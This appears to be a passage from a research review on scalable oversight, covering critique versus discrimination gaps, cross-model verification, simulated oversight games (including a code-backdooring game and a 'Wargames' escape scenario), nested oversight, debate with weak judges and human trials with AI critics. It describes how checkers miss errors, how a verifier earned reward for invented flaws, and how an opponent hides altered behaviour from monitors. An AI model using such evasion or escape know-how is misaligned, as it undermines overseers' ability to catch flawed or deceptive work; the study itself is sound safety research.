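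The synthetic tasks avoid this problem but have another, because the check on each critique gives C an advantage over D. Suppose a model can't tell which of two sums is wrong, so its flaw estimates identify the wrong one half the time. When asked to criticise both, it guesses which digit is wrong in each, and its critique of the wrong sum happens to name a real error in 40 per cent of cases. No critique of the correct sum can be valid. The check therefore identifies the wrong sum in 40 pairs out of 100, and choosing at random gets half of the other 60 right, for a total of 70. Critique appears to beat discrimination by 20 percentage points, even though the model couldn't tell which sum was wrong.

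Saunders and colleagues suspected that this search effect explains the negative gaps on addition, sorting and RACE. They proposed replacing the check with the model's own estimate of whether its critique is helpful, but didn't test whether this would reverse the result on those tasks. The effect isn't merely an artefact, because an overseer who can verify each claim has the same advantage in practice, though it disappears when claims become too hard to check. The positive gaps for summaries and 3-SAT are more striking because critique did worse there even with this extra help.

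Better prompting or sampling might close the gap. A test of this kind can show that a model knows something, but failing to get the model to state it doesn't show that the model can't. Saunders and colleagues tried more sampling. C rose when a person saw eight critiques of each summary instead of one, and it rose more than when the model chose the best of eight for the person to see. C still seemed to fall short of D.

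They also gave their largest model pairs of summaries in which a person had written one honestly and the other to mislead, so the correct choice didn't depend on a labeller finding the flaw. The model scored the helpfulness of its own critiques, with no human check. Generating more critiques and using the highest score made the choices more accurate, but they never became as accurate as the model's direct flaw estimates, and the improvement seemed to be levelling off. The helpfulness score may have ranked trivial complaints above serious ones, so some of the shortfall could come from the model's scoring rather than the critiques it wrote.

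These results weaken the objection but don't refute it. The critics gave a yes-or-no verdict and immediately wrote their critiques, without first reasoning through the text as newer models can. They had also been trained only to imitate human critiques, and Saunders and colleagues noted that such critics were unlikely to write anything a labeller wouldn't have written. The researchers also didn't know whether the favourable trend in self-critique would continue if models were trained with reinforcement learning both to answer and to critique.

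### Critics trained with reinforcement learning

McAleese and colleagues later trained critics with reinforcement learning, using the same starting model as ChatGPT and less computing power for fine-tuning. In *DeepCritic* (2025), supervised training on 4,500 selected critiques raised a small model's score for judging solutions from 34.1 to 54.1, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 63.5. The score measures whether the critic's judgments are correct, so these gains could come from better discrimination as much as from better explanations.

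Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the problems in a mathematical proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. Rewarding only the score let the verifier earn full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly, even if the flaws it listed did not exist. They therefore added a second model, trained on expert ratings, to check whether the listed problems existed and justified the score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before.

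Critique improved while discrimination stayed the same, which suggests that training can narrow the CD gap. But the checking model supplied both the reward and the quality ratings, so some of the gain may come from learning to write critiques that score well with that particular model. The experiment also didn't compare models of different sizes, so it can't show whether the improvement would keep pace with a stronger generator.

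### No repetition on recent models

No published study appears to have repeated the three-way measurement on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest work covers only parts of it. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether frontier models can choose the sounder of two machine learning experiments that differ by a single planted flaw. The models miss many of the flaws and tend to favour specific, conventional-looking designs, even when the flaw lies in those features. The benchmark doesn't test whether the same models would make such mistakes when designing experiments, so it measures a form of D but not G.

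Many newer tests of critique can't measure the CD gap because they don't score the critique separately from the verdict. *RealCritic* (2025) criticises an earlier benchmark for treating a critique as good whenever its verdict on the answer is correct, even if the critique itself is poor. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) makes a similar complaint about oversight research, which mostly measures whether judges reach the right verdict and seldom whether they found the real error. The paper provides solutions in which experts have marked the errors, so researchers can check both.

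A model can detect a bug and still explain it wrongly. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026), an audit of this problem, describes a program that frees a block of memory and then reads from it while writing a log entry. A model correctly reported this type of bug but blamed an earlier line, because an outdated comment suggested that the memory was freed there. A developer who trusted the explanation could change the wrong line and leave the bug in place.

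Hu and colleagues had two security experts review four models' answers on 64 pairs of functions, each a vulnerable version and its repaired version. The models were right about whether a function was vulnerable 46 to 60 per cent of the time, but named the correct type of vulnerability only 3 to 16 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent on the first question, so although the difference looks like a large CD gap, many of the correct verdicts may have been luck rather than knowledge the models left unstated.

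*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports stronger signs of hidden knowledge. When researchers inserted errors into a model's written reasoning, the model could often recover and give the right final answer. Models almost never recovered from their own errors. The highest recovery rate was 1.9 per cent, for a small model on school mathematics problems, and every other rate was below 1 per cent. The researchers describe this as a critique ability that models have but don't use on their own work. But models may recover from inserted errors simply because those errors contradict what they would have worked out, whereas their own errors may reflect something they don't know. In that case, tests that plant errors would overestimate how well a model can criticise its own flaws.

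## How well models check the work of stronger and weaker models

When a model checks its own work, improving the model changes both the work and the check. To separate these effects, researchers pair many solvers with many checkers. The solver, standing in for the policy, answers questions with known answers, and the checker, standing in for the evaluator, accepts or rejects them. Researchers can then count how often a checker accepts a wrong answer. Only the pairs in which the solver is the stronger model resemble oversight.

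### How much a check improves a solver's answers

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more accurate a solver's answers become after a checker filters them, and calls this difference the generation-verification gap. In the paper's example, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The solver produces five answers, and three give the right amount, $10, so its accuracy is 60 per cent. The checker accepts two of the right answers and a wrong one that adds an imaginary $2 bonus. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 66.7 per cent, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points. The relative gap divides this by the 40 points between the solver's accuracy and 100 per cent, which gives 17 per cent.

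Researchers sampled 128 answers to each question in two sets of mathematics problems from models of several families. When models explained their reasoning before scoring their own answers, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used for pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text). The absolute gap showed no similar trend, and the smallest models gained nothing from checking themselves.

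The solver and the checker are the same model here, so the apparent scaling involves no capability gap between them. Song and colleagues also varied the solver and checker separately. The table gives the absolute gaps, in percentage points, for four Qwen-2 models on school mathematics problems. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Solver | Checker: 0.5B | Checker: 1.5B | Checker: 7B | Checker: 72B |
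|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.64 | 2.36 | 5.06 | 21.60 |
| 1.5B | 0.10 | 2.78 | 3.79 | 15.14 |
| 7B | −1.35 | 1.55 | 1.97 | 5.30 |
| 72B | −3.09 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 2.28 |

Larger checkers help more, but as the solver grows, each checker's benefit shrinks or barely increases. In the six cases where the solver is larger than the checker, results range from a gain of 1.55 points to a loss of 3.09. Some of the decline is unavoidable because a better solver leaves fewer errors to remove. But having fewer errors to remove can't explain the losses, which mean the answers the checker kept were worse than the solver's average. The pattern is weaker in the Llama-2 family, where the smallest checker, with the same scoring method, gained about 0.3 points regardless of the solver's size.

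### Verifier gain and what it leaves out

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models from seven families on nine sets of tasks, including Sudoku, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Their measure, verifier gain, is the checker's precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) minus the solver's accuracy:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

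It estimates the improvement from repeatedly asking the solver until the checker accepts an answer. When this procedure was run on 144 pairs of models, with up to ten attempts per question, the predicted gains matched the actual ones well.

Suppose a checker accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. The invented figures below show the results when it checks 100 answers from each of two solvers.

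| | Weaker solver | Stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 54 of 60 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 of 40 | 3 of 10 |
| Precision | 81.8% | 96.4% |
| Verifier gain | 21.8 points | 6.4 points |
| Gain as a share of the room for improvement | 55% | 64% |

The checker is equally good in both columns, yet verifier gain falls by more than two thirds while the relative measure rises. A fall in verifier gain therefore does not prove that oversight is stalling. Some of the growth in the relative gap that Song and colleagues found could also occur even if larger models were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The false acceptance rate avoids this problem, as it is 30 per cent for both solvers.

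### Why newer models gain little from checking themselves

Lu and colleagues had models check their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. Checks across families gave the largest gains and self-checks the smallest, and more accurate models did not gain more from checking themselves. More capable checkers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

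One likely reason is that newer models already check their work while solving, so they have corrected the mistakes they can recognise and gain little from checking again. Lu and colleagues searched the models' written solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found them in 96 per cent of outputs from Qwen3 and 73 per cent from DeepSeek, but in only 1 to 2 per cent from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

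Checkers also tend to accept answers that resemble their own. Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' written solutions were and found that checkers accepted more wrong answers when the similarity was greater. When the two models came from different families, greater similarity also went with smaller gains from checking. Training models to reason seems to strengthen this tendency. The Qwen models trained for reasoning accepted more of their own wrong answers than versions that had only been pre-trained, and they gained less from checking themselves, but they were better at checking models from other families.

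These results qualify the trend that Song and colleagues reported. Song and colleagues used only pre-trained models, and Lu and colleagues also found larger gains from self-checks in older families. The measures differed too, since Song and colleagues found the trend only in the relative gap, whereas Lu and colleagues' verifier gain is absolute. Repeated self-checking had a limit even for the older models. When Song and colleagues retrained models on answers the models had accepted, the gap shrank to almost zero within a few rounds.

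This is a reason for oversight to use a critic from a different family than the policy, though it is less clear how much that would help. A strong checker's average across other families includes many weak solvers, so its good results partly come from checking models weaker than itself, whereas oversight needs weaker models to check stronger ones.

Gains were also larger for logic puzzles and mathematics than for questions that depend on knowledge, where checking a claim takes much the same knowledge as making it. Leike's premise that evaluation is easier than generation therefore fits Sudoku puzzles much better than chemistry questions.

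### Stronger solvers make errors that are harder to catch

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, reported separately how often models accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, so their study comes closer to the test of scaling described earlier. They tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered about 4,400 questions 64 times each, drawn from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then checked a sample of answers from all 15 models, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers where possible.

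Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B, acting as a checker, rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. They used questions that every solver had answered wrongly at least once, so the gap isn't due to the solvers failing on different questions.

The two solvers also differ in family, and Qwen3-32B comes from the same developer as the checker. Similarities between its answers and the checker's could explain some of the difference but are unlikely to explain all of it, because the pattern held in all three subject areas and for nearly all checkers. GPT-4o, which is unrelated to the other models, also caught far fewer errors from strong solvers.

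Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the kind of errors stronger solvers make. Weak solvers often contradict themselves or make other mistakes that are visible on the surface. A strong solver may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, producing a well-organised but wrong answer. A separate model that searched the solutions for surface errors found fewer as solvers improved.

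Checkers also accepted slightly more correct answers from stronger solvers, with the rate approaching 100 per cent. Some of the rise in false acceptance may therefore be general leniency towards well-written answers, although false acceptance rose far more than acceptance of correct answers. A stricter pass mark could partly correct this leniency, but the checkers had no pass mark to adjust because they gave only a verdict of correct or incorrect.

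All of these models are well behind the current frontier, so the rates are out of date. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with two checkers that reason at length before giving a verdict. These caught more errors on easier questions, but they too caught fewer when the solver was stronger.

### Better checkers help least on the hardest questions

Question difficulty had a different effect from solver strength. On harder questions, checkers rejected more right answers, but their ability to catch wrong ones showed no consistent trend. Checkers often solve the question themselves and compare results, so a checker that gets the question wrong may reject a right answer. When checkers rejected right answers to hard questions, their own solutions contained a mistake in 39 per cent of cases. In one question, two people each had a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours, and each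 in turn moved a random ball to the other's bag. A small model correctly answered that the bags had a one-in-three chance of ending up with the same contents, but GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect.

A checker that answers the question itself and accepts only answers that match its own can do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the checker always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every right answer. When the solver is also wrong, the two agree about half the time, so the checker accepts about half of the wrong answers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on right and wrong answers, is (0 + 50) / 2 = 25 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why checkers scored below chance on some hard logic questions.

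They defined difficulty by how often the 15 models solved a question, and compared each checker's own ability to solve problems with its balanced accuracy. The relationship took three forms:

- On hard questions, which the models solved in 10 to 30 per cent of attempts, more capable checkers were barely better. In mathematics, accuracy levelled off at around 65 per cent after an initial rise, and in the other subjects it stayed flat.
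- On medium questions, solved in 40 to 50 per cent of attempts, checking accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the checker's ability.
- On easy questions, solved in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts, accuracy rose steadily until the checker could solve about 90 per cent of them itself. Beyond that point, small differences in ability went with large differences in checking.

The result for hard questions is the most worrying for oversight because it suggests that a somewhat better checker may not help where people most need one. But it holds only over the range of checkers tested. A question that few of these models could solve might be of medium difficulty for a much stronger group, and checking might then improve with ability again.

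Strong solvers' answers were also hard to check. On mathematics questions, filtering their answers with a checker raised accuracy by about 10 points at most, and GPT-4o did little better as the checker than a model with 7 billion parameters. Checking helped weaker solvers more. On one set of 181 fairly easy problems, filtering by GPT-4o cut the difference in accuracy between Gemma models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters from 10.3 to 2.5 points. A developer could therefore sometimes use a weaker model whose mistakes are easier to catch, but this would narrow the capability gap rather than make oversight work across a wide one.

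### Can a weaker critic still help?

A critic that can't judge an answer may still point out a missed condition or boundary case. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such hints help a stronger model. The strong model answered a question, a weaker model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. Neither model received further training for this test.

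On 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the strong model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 71.67 to 75.00 per cent with critiques from a model that could solve only 40 per cent of the problems itself. The gain was two problems, 45 instead of 43, and could easily be chance. Another pair of models improved by 1.5 points on graduate-level science questions and by 10.5 points on a test of following instructions. Jin and colleagues did not test how much the strong model would have improved by revising without a critique, so the critiques may not account for all of the improvement.

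Bad critiques could cancel out the benefit. On the science questions, critiques raised the share that the strong model answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts from 83.8 to 90.4 per cent. When Jin and colleagues reused critiques that had turned right answers into wrong ones, the share was 83.3 per cent. They could identify those critiques only because they knew the right answers.

They relied on the same knowledge when they later trained strong models with critiques from weak models. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and useful and the revised answer was correct. Average accuracy on 121 science questions rose from 38.2 per cent to a peak of 42.7, then fell to 39.3 by the end of training. An overseer who doesn't know the right answers couldn't filter critiques this way, so the training result provides little evidence about oversight beyond the evaluator's knowledge.

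Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, compared revision with and without a critique, though for writing tasks. A model with 8 billion parameters revised its drafts, and an automatic evaluator scored them out of 100. Revising without a critique raised the average score by 0.97 points. A critique from an untrained model with 120 billion parameters raised it by 1.49, so about two thirds of that improvement might have come from revision alone. An 8-billion-parameter critic, trained to give feedback that this particular writer could use, raised it by 2.78. When the researchers gave each draft this critic's comments on a different draft, the gain fell to 0.55, so the content of the critique evidently mattered.

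Kim and colleagues also replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with a 32-billion-parameter one, keeping the draft and reviser the same. Another model rated the larger critic's comments as better, but two small revisers followed them less closely. For the 8-billion-parameter reviser, the rating for critique quality rose by 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, while the rating for following the critique fell by 0.22. Its revisions still improved slightly more than before, by 0.09 points. Replacing the reviser with a larger one made much more difference, raising the rating for following the same critique by at least a full point.

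In one example, the task was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters and themes. The smaller critic suggested a few separate changes, such as adding a former rival, and the reviser made most of them. The larger critic suggested making the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending fit together. The reviser added a few symbols but didn't connect the rival to the climax. Kim and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the problem and don't claim that smaller critics are generally better.

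A weak critic may improve a strong policy's revisions without improving oversight. Its criticism may lead the policy to correct errors that the policy can recognise once prompted, so the evaluator receives better work. But the evaluator still has to decide whether to accept that work, and the remaining errors may be ones that neither model noticed.

### What models cannot tell us about people

A small model used in place of a human checker may miss different errors than a person would. If models accept wrong answers mainly because they reason in similar ways, people might catch some errors that every model misses. But people could be misled just as easily if the main cause is that the answers are coherent and well written. Experiments that use only models can't settle which is true for people.

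Checkers' scores also don't measure what a person would do with a warning. Small revisers struggled with ambitious critiques because they had to carry out the changes, whereas a human evaluator may only have to understand the objection. People can also look things up, run a program or ask a colleague, but they get tired, run out of time and may trust an assistant too much. Any of these differences could make the benefit of assistance larger or smaller than a checker's score suggests.

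The solvers also were not trained against these particular checkers. Adversarial games add some of that pressure by having one side try to get bad work past the other.

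## Simulated contests between a weak overseer and a stronger system

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four such games against one another and estimated how the overseer's chance of winning depends on the capability gap. The overseer corresponds to the evaluator, and the opponent, which tries to get past the overseer, corresponds to the policy. Only debate gives the overseer any help, so the other three games show how a weaker model performs alone.

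### How the ratings work

Every model plays both roles, and its results give it a separate Elo rating for each. Elo is a scale from chess on which the difference between two ratings gives the expected score. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give an even chance, and an overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or 9 per cent.

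These ratings measure skill at one role in one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They then proposed a simple link between the two. Below some level of general ability, g₁, a model can't really play, and its skill stays flat at a low level, S₁. Above a higher level, g₂, it plays as well as the game allows, and its skill is flat again. In between, skill rises in a straight line:

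skill = S₁ + α(g − g₁)

The slope α is the number of points of skill in the role that a model gains for each point of general ability.

The first test of this was a counting game. Two players take turns counting up from 1, each saying the next one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then stopping at 6, 11 and 16. Models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings showed all three phases. Weak models often broke the rules, stronger ones improved steadily, and the strongest played perfectly. Among the strongest models, the first player's rating levelled off above the second player's, so a role can keep an advantage however capable the players become.

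### Why the two slopes matter

Suppose the overseer and its opponent start with equal skill, and both models then gain 400 points of general ability. If the overseer's slope is 0.5 and the opponent's is 1.0, the overseer gains 200 points of skill and the opponent gains 400. The overseer is then 200 points behind and wins about 24 per cent of games. If the slopes are reversed, it wins about 76 per cent.

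In this example the models improve together, so the capability gap stays the same. If only the opponent improves, the overseer's slope has no effect.

| Overseer's slope | Opponent's slope | Overseer wins if both gain 400 points | Overseer wins if only the opponent gains 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 24% | 9% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 76% | 24% |

The last column is closer to the situation of human evaluators. A steep slope for the overseer helps only if the overseer is itself an AI system that people can trust, or if better AI help raises a person's skill in the same way. An overseer whose skill doesn't change will keep succeeding only if the opponent's slope is close to zero.

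### The four games

In the party game Mafia, five villagers, who act as the overseers, try to identify a sixth player who secretly eliminates one of them each night. Performance in both roles improved with general ability, but it improved faster for the villagers. Engels and colleagues tested only one set-up, and note that adding a second Mafia player, who could collude with the first, might change these rates.

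In the debate game, the overseer is a judge who reads three rounds of argument. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to test truthfulness, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters had roughly the same rating as weaker ones. Two other question sets gave similar results, and on a fourth the ratings for both roles were mostly flat. Engels and colleagues consider this promising because the judge's success seems to depend little on who is debating. But making the debaters stronger also strengthens the one arguing for the right answer. The two improvements may cancel out, as supporters of debate would hope, but then the results are weak evidence about how well a judge can oversee a system that no opponent contradicts. More capable judges may also do better because they already know more of the answers.

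The code game starts with a working solution to a programming problem. The opponent alters it so that it still passes its original tests but behaves differently on an input the opponent chooses, and the overseer inspects the result. The opponent's line was steeper than the overseer's, which was nearly flat. This looks like the worst pattern of the four, but the opponents started much lower, and even the strongest barely won half their games against the weakest overseers.

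The line is steep because stronger models made more alterations that worked. They were no better at hiding a working alteration from a given overseer. Once nearly all alterations work, the line may flatten unless models also get better at concealment. Engels and colleagues add that the alterations were typically obvious to human reviewers. The win rate has another weakness as a measure of oversight because it counts only programs the opponent set out to alter, so an overseer that flagged everything would never lose.

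In the fourth game, Wargames, a fictional company's AI system tries to gain trust and escape over five simulated months while a monitoring system tries to stop it. Each side submits five actions a month. A third model, always Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates the events and decides at the end whether the system escaped. Models with greater general ability were better monitors but hardly better at escaping, perhaps because all the models came up with the same kinds of plan. The AI player often escaped, but only in the narrator's story, and a model that can write a convincing escape plan may be unable to carry it out.

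### Splitting the gap into steps

An overseer that can't handle a much stronger system might handle one that is only slightly stronger. In nested oversight, once that slightly stronger system has been successfully overseen, it oversees a third, and so on. The idea resembles recursive reward modelling. Engels and colleagues worked out when such a chain should work better than overseeing the strongest system directly.

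Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Let Δ be the total gap in general ability, n the number of equal steps, and A the opponent's advantage in skill over an overseer of the same general ability. A is negative if the game favours the overseer. If both slopes are 1, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

p(n) = (1 + 10^((A + Δ/n)/400))^(−n)

More steps make each contest easier, because Δ/n shrinks, but they also add contests the overseer can lose. The table applies the formula to a gap of 800 points.

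| Steps | Game favours the overseer by 400 points | Game favours neither side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

In the middle column, four steps give the overseer nearly four times the chance of success that one step does, and eight steps are too many. In the last column, every extra step lowers the chance of success. The overseer would win only half the time even against an equally strong system, so each step would at least halve its chance of success. Nested oversight therefore needs games that strongly favour the overseer when the two sides are equally able. When the overseer's advantage in the game is overwhelming, the best number of steps approaches Δ × ln(10)/400, or one step for about every 174 points.

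Engels and colleagues applied this to the lines from their own games to estimate the chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points stronger than the first overseer. One version of the paper gives 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for the code game and 9.4 per cent for Wargames. Another gives 51.4 per cent for debate and 9.8 per cent for Wargames. The chance generally fell further as the gap grew.

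These numbers are bleak, but they can't be compared across games. A judge guessing at random would win half of all single debates, so the debate estimate is hardly better than chance if it relies on one step. If it relies on two, the judge is right about 72 per cent of the time at each. Wargames has the lowest figure, even though the slopes favour the overseer, because the AI player tends to escape whatever the gap. That figure probably reflects the game's setup more than the effect of a widening gap.

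### How much weight the estimates can bear

The estimates extend the lines well beyond the data. The models' Arena ratings ran from 1103, for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, to 1377, for a version of ChatGPT. The span is only 274 points, so nobody observed a contest across a gap of 400. Engels and colleagues also assumed that neither side's skill levels off, although their own model includes levelling off. The overseer would do better than they estimate if the opponent's skill levelled off first, and worse if its own did.

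Arena ratings are also an imperfect measure of general ability. They reflect which answers people like, and Engels and colleagues suspect that this explains some outliers in the counting game, where a model's rating didn't match its play. The ratings also compress large differences in ability. Under the Elo formula, the top model would win about 83 per cent of votes against the weakest, even though the top model was then among the best chatbots available and the weakest was small enough to run on a phone. On tasks where most answers look fine to voters, two models could have similar ratings but very different abilities, and the slopes would then depend on voters' taste as well as the models' ability.

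Researchers told the opponent models to deceive but did not train them to, partly because many were proprietary and couldn't be retrained by outsiders. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that Engels and colleagues left it out. A flat line for the opponent could therefore mean that ability doesn't help with deception, or only that these models hadn't been trained for it. Training an opponent to win could make its line much steeper, and the estimates above would then be too optimistic.

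The full chain is also untested, because each experiment covered only one step. The formula treats the steps as independent, but in a real chain an overseer that misses a flaw could pass it on to later systems. Nested oversight also needs each success to produce a system fit to oversee the next one. None of the four games tests this. Catching the Mafia player, for example, doesn't make that player trustworthy.

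### Debates in front of weaker judges

The debate result doesn't show whether the judges needed the debate at all. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) had already compared judges with and without a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. The study used nine sets of questions, and each question had two possible answers.

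Debate consistently beat consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. But the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time with nobody to contradict it, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge makes consultancy easy to beat. An unaided judge is a harder baseline, but when the questions were about an article that only the debaters could read, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than without help. The judges did better still when they could read the article themselves, so much of the benefit came from the facts that the debaters quoted.

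When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics or science questions, the benefit of debate nearly vanished. GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better with a debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better without one, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. Oversight will have to bridge a gap in ability as well as in information, and debate gave little or no help with the ability gap in these tests.

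Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the stronger model argued for the answer it believed, which is closer to how a policy behaves. Judges mostly agreed with a lone consultant, whether it was right or wrong. When a second debater opposed the model's choice, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but they also rejected more of the right ones. They may therefore have accepted fewer wrong answers partly because they became stricter overall.

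Kenton and colleagues rated the strength of five debaters by how often they persuaded the judge. Judges were slightly more accurate when the debaters were stronger, mainly on questions about articles hidden from the judge. This weakly supports Irving and colleagues' prediction that accuracy should hold up as both sides get stronger. The debaters' training included honesty, which may have handicapped whichever one had to defend a falsehood.

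### When a critic changes the verdict

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) drops the requirement to defend an assigned answer. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

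They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of one score for how well the judge identifies right solutions and another for how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly. The table shows how much the critic raised that score and how many problems each model could solve alone.

| Task | Stronger model (problems solved) | Judge (problems solved) | Gain from debate, in points |
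|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |

The size of the capability gap doesn't explain which pairs benefited. The two pairs with the widest gaps gained a lot, but two coding pairs with almost equal gaps had opposite results. Debate also doesn't always help when evaluation is easier than generation. The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairs, but debate had no effect in two of them.

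Two other conditions did match the results. In the pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less when there was a critic. In transcripts of correct verdicts, Elasky and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but only 16 to 31 per cent with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the objection as if it were a witness's testimony.

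Where debate worked, judges endorsed 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. This is better evidence than Kenton and colleagues had, because stricter judging alone wouldn't produce this result. However, there were only five pairs, and the puzzles were much harder than the programming problems. The two conditions also always held or failed together, so we can't tell which matters more.

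Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. Dropping the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, and Kenton and colleagues found that cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect. The long exchanges that debate theory relies on have not yet been shown to help a judge who only has to reach a verdict. They may be more useful when the verdicts train the policy, since *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) suggests that extra rounds help more in that setting if the judge is weak.

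As the capability gap grows, one of the two conditions in the study by Elasky and colleagues is likely to become easier to meet and the other harder. A critic that improves along with the policy should outperform the judge more easily and so have more to offer, but the judge should find its claims harder to check. Judges in the successful pairs ended up within three points of the critic's score, so in effect they adopted its verdicts. That works well when the critic is trying to help, but a judge that can no longer check the critic's claims would adopt a misleading critic's verdicts just as readily.

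## Trials of AI help for people reviewing summaries, code and facts

Trials with people are slower and more expensive than contests between models, but they show how human evaluators respond to an AI's warnings. The two best-known trials come from OpenAI and tested AI critics that are now several generations old. Their findings about the human reviewers are less dated, because people have not improved as fast as the models.

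### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to write down every flaw they could find in a summary. In the assisted version, labellers also saw up to eight critiques from the researchers' best model, ranked by how helpful the model predicted each would be, and could adopt one with a click. The summaries came from the same model, from people writing honestly, and from people who planted a flaw that was hard to detect. Labellers reviewed each of these three types with and without help, which made six conditions, and a different labeller took each condition for every summary.

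Labellers with AI help found about 50 per cent more flaws. When reviewing the model's own summaries, unaided labellers found something to criticise 54 per cent of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Assisted labellers did so 78 per cent of the time and gave an average rating of 4.9. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but assisted labellers also found more major and critical ones. They took about as long as unaided labellers.

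Labellers might have achieved this by accepting whatever the model suggested, since they edited only 15 per cent of the critiques they adopted. To check, the researchers asked the people who had planted the flaws to review the results. These reviewers found that labellers had identified the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time with help and 27 per cent without. The share of critiques they considered valid was similar, at 71 per cent with help and 73 per cent without.

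The number of valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. If the shares apply to these averages, invalid critiques rose too, from about 0.23 to 0.39. An evaluator who rejected every summary that received a critique would therefore reject more good summaries as well as more flawed ones.

Labellers missed 73 per cent of the planted flaws without help and 55 per cent with it, so the critic removed only about a quarter of their misses. They could probably have found many of these flaws on their own. The texts were at most a few thousand words long, and labellers were told to read only as much as the task required. The critic had also learned from critiques by the same pool of labellers, and Saunders and colleagues described the arrangement as using models to make labellers more careful.

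### Catching bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues tested their critic, called CriticGPT, on programming, a harder task. To create its training data, contractors planted bugs in code. After planting a bug, a contractor ran an existing critic three times and was supposed to try a subtler bug if the critic caught it every time. In one example, a function was meant to create several separate lists. The contractor changed it to create several references to a single list, so editing one would change them all. For each program it reviewed, CriticGPT searched 28 sampled critiques for one that had a high predicted rating and raised enough problems.

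The human reviewers were contractors who worked on ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did, and so did ChatGPT when prompted to write critiques. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to contractors making fewer comments when they worked alone. Contractors also sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, such as how a particular Python library behaves, and some bugs were hard to spot.

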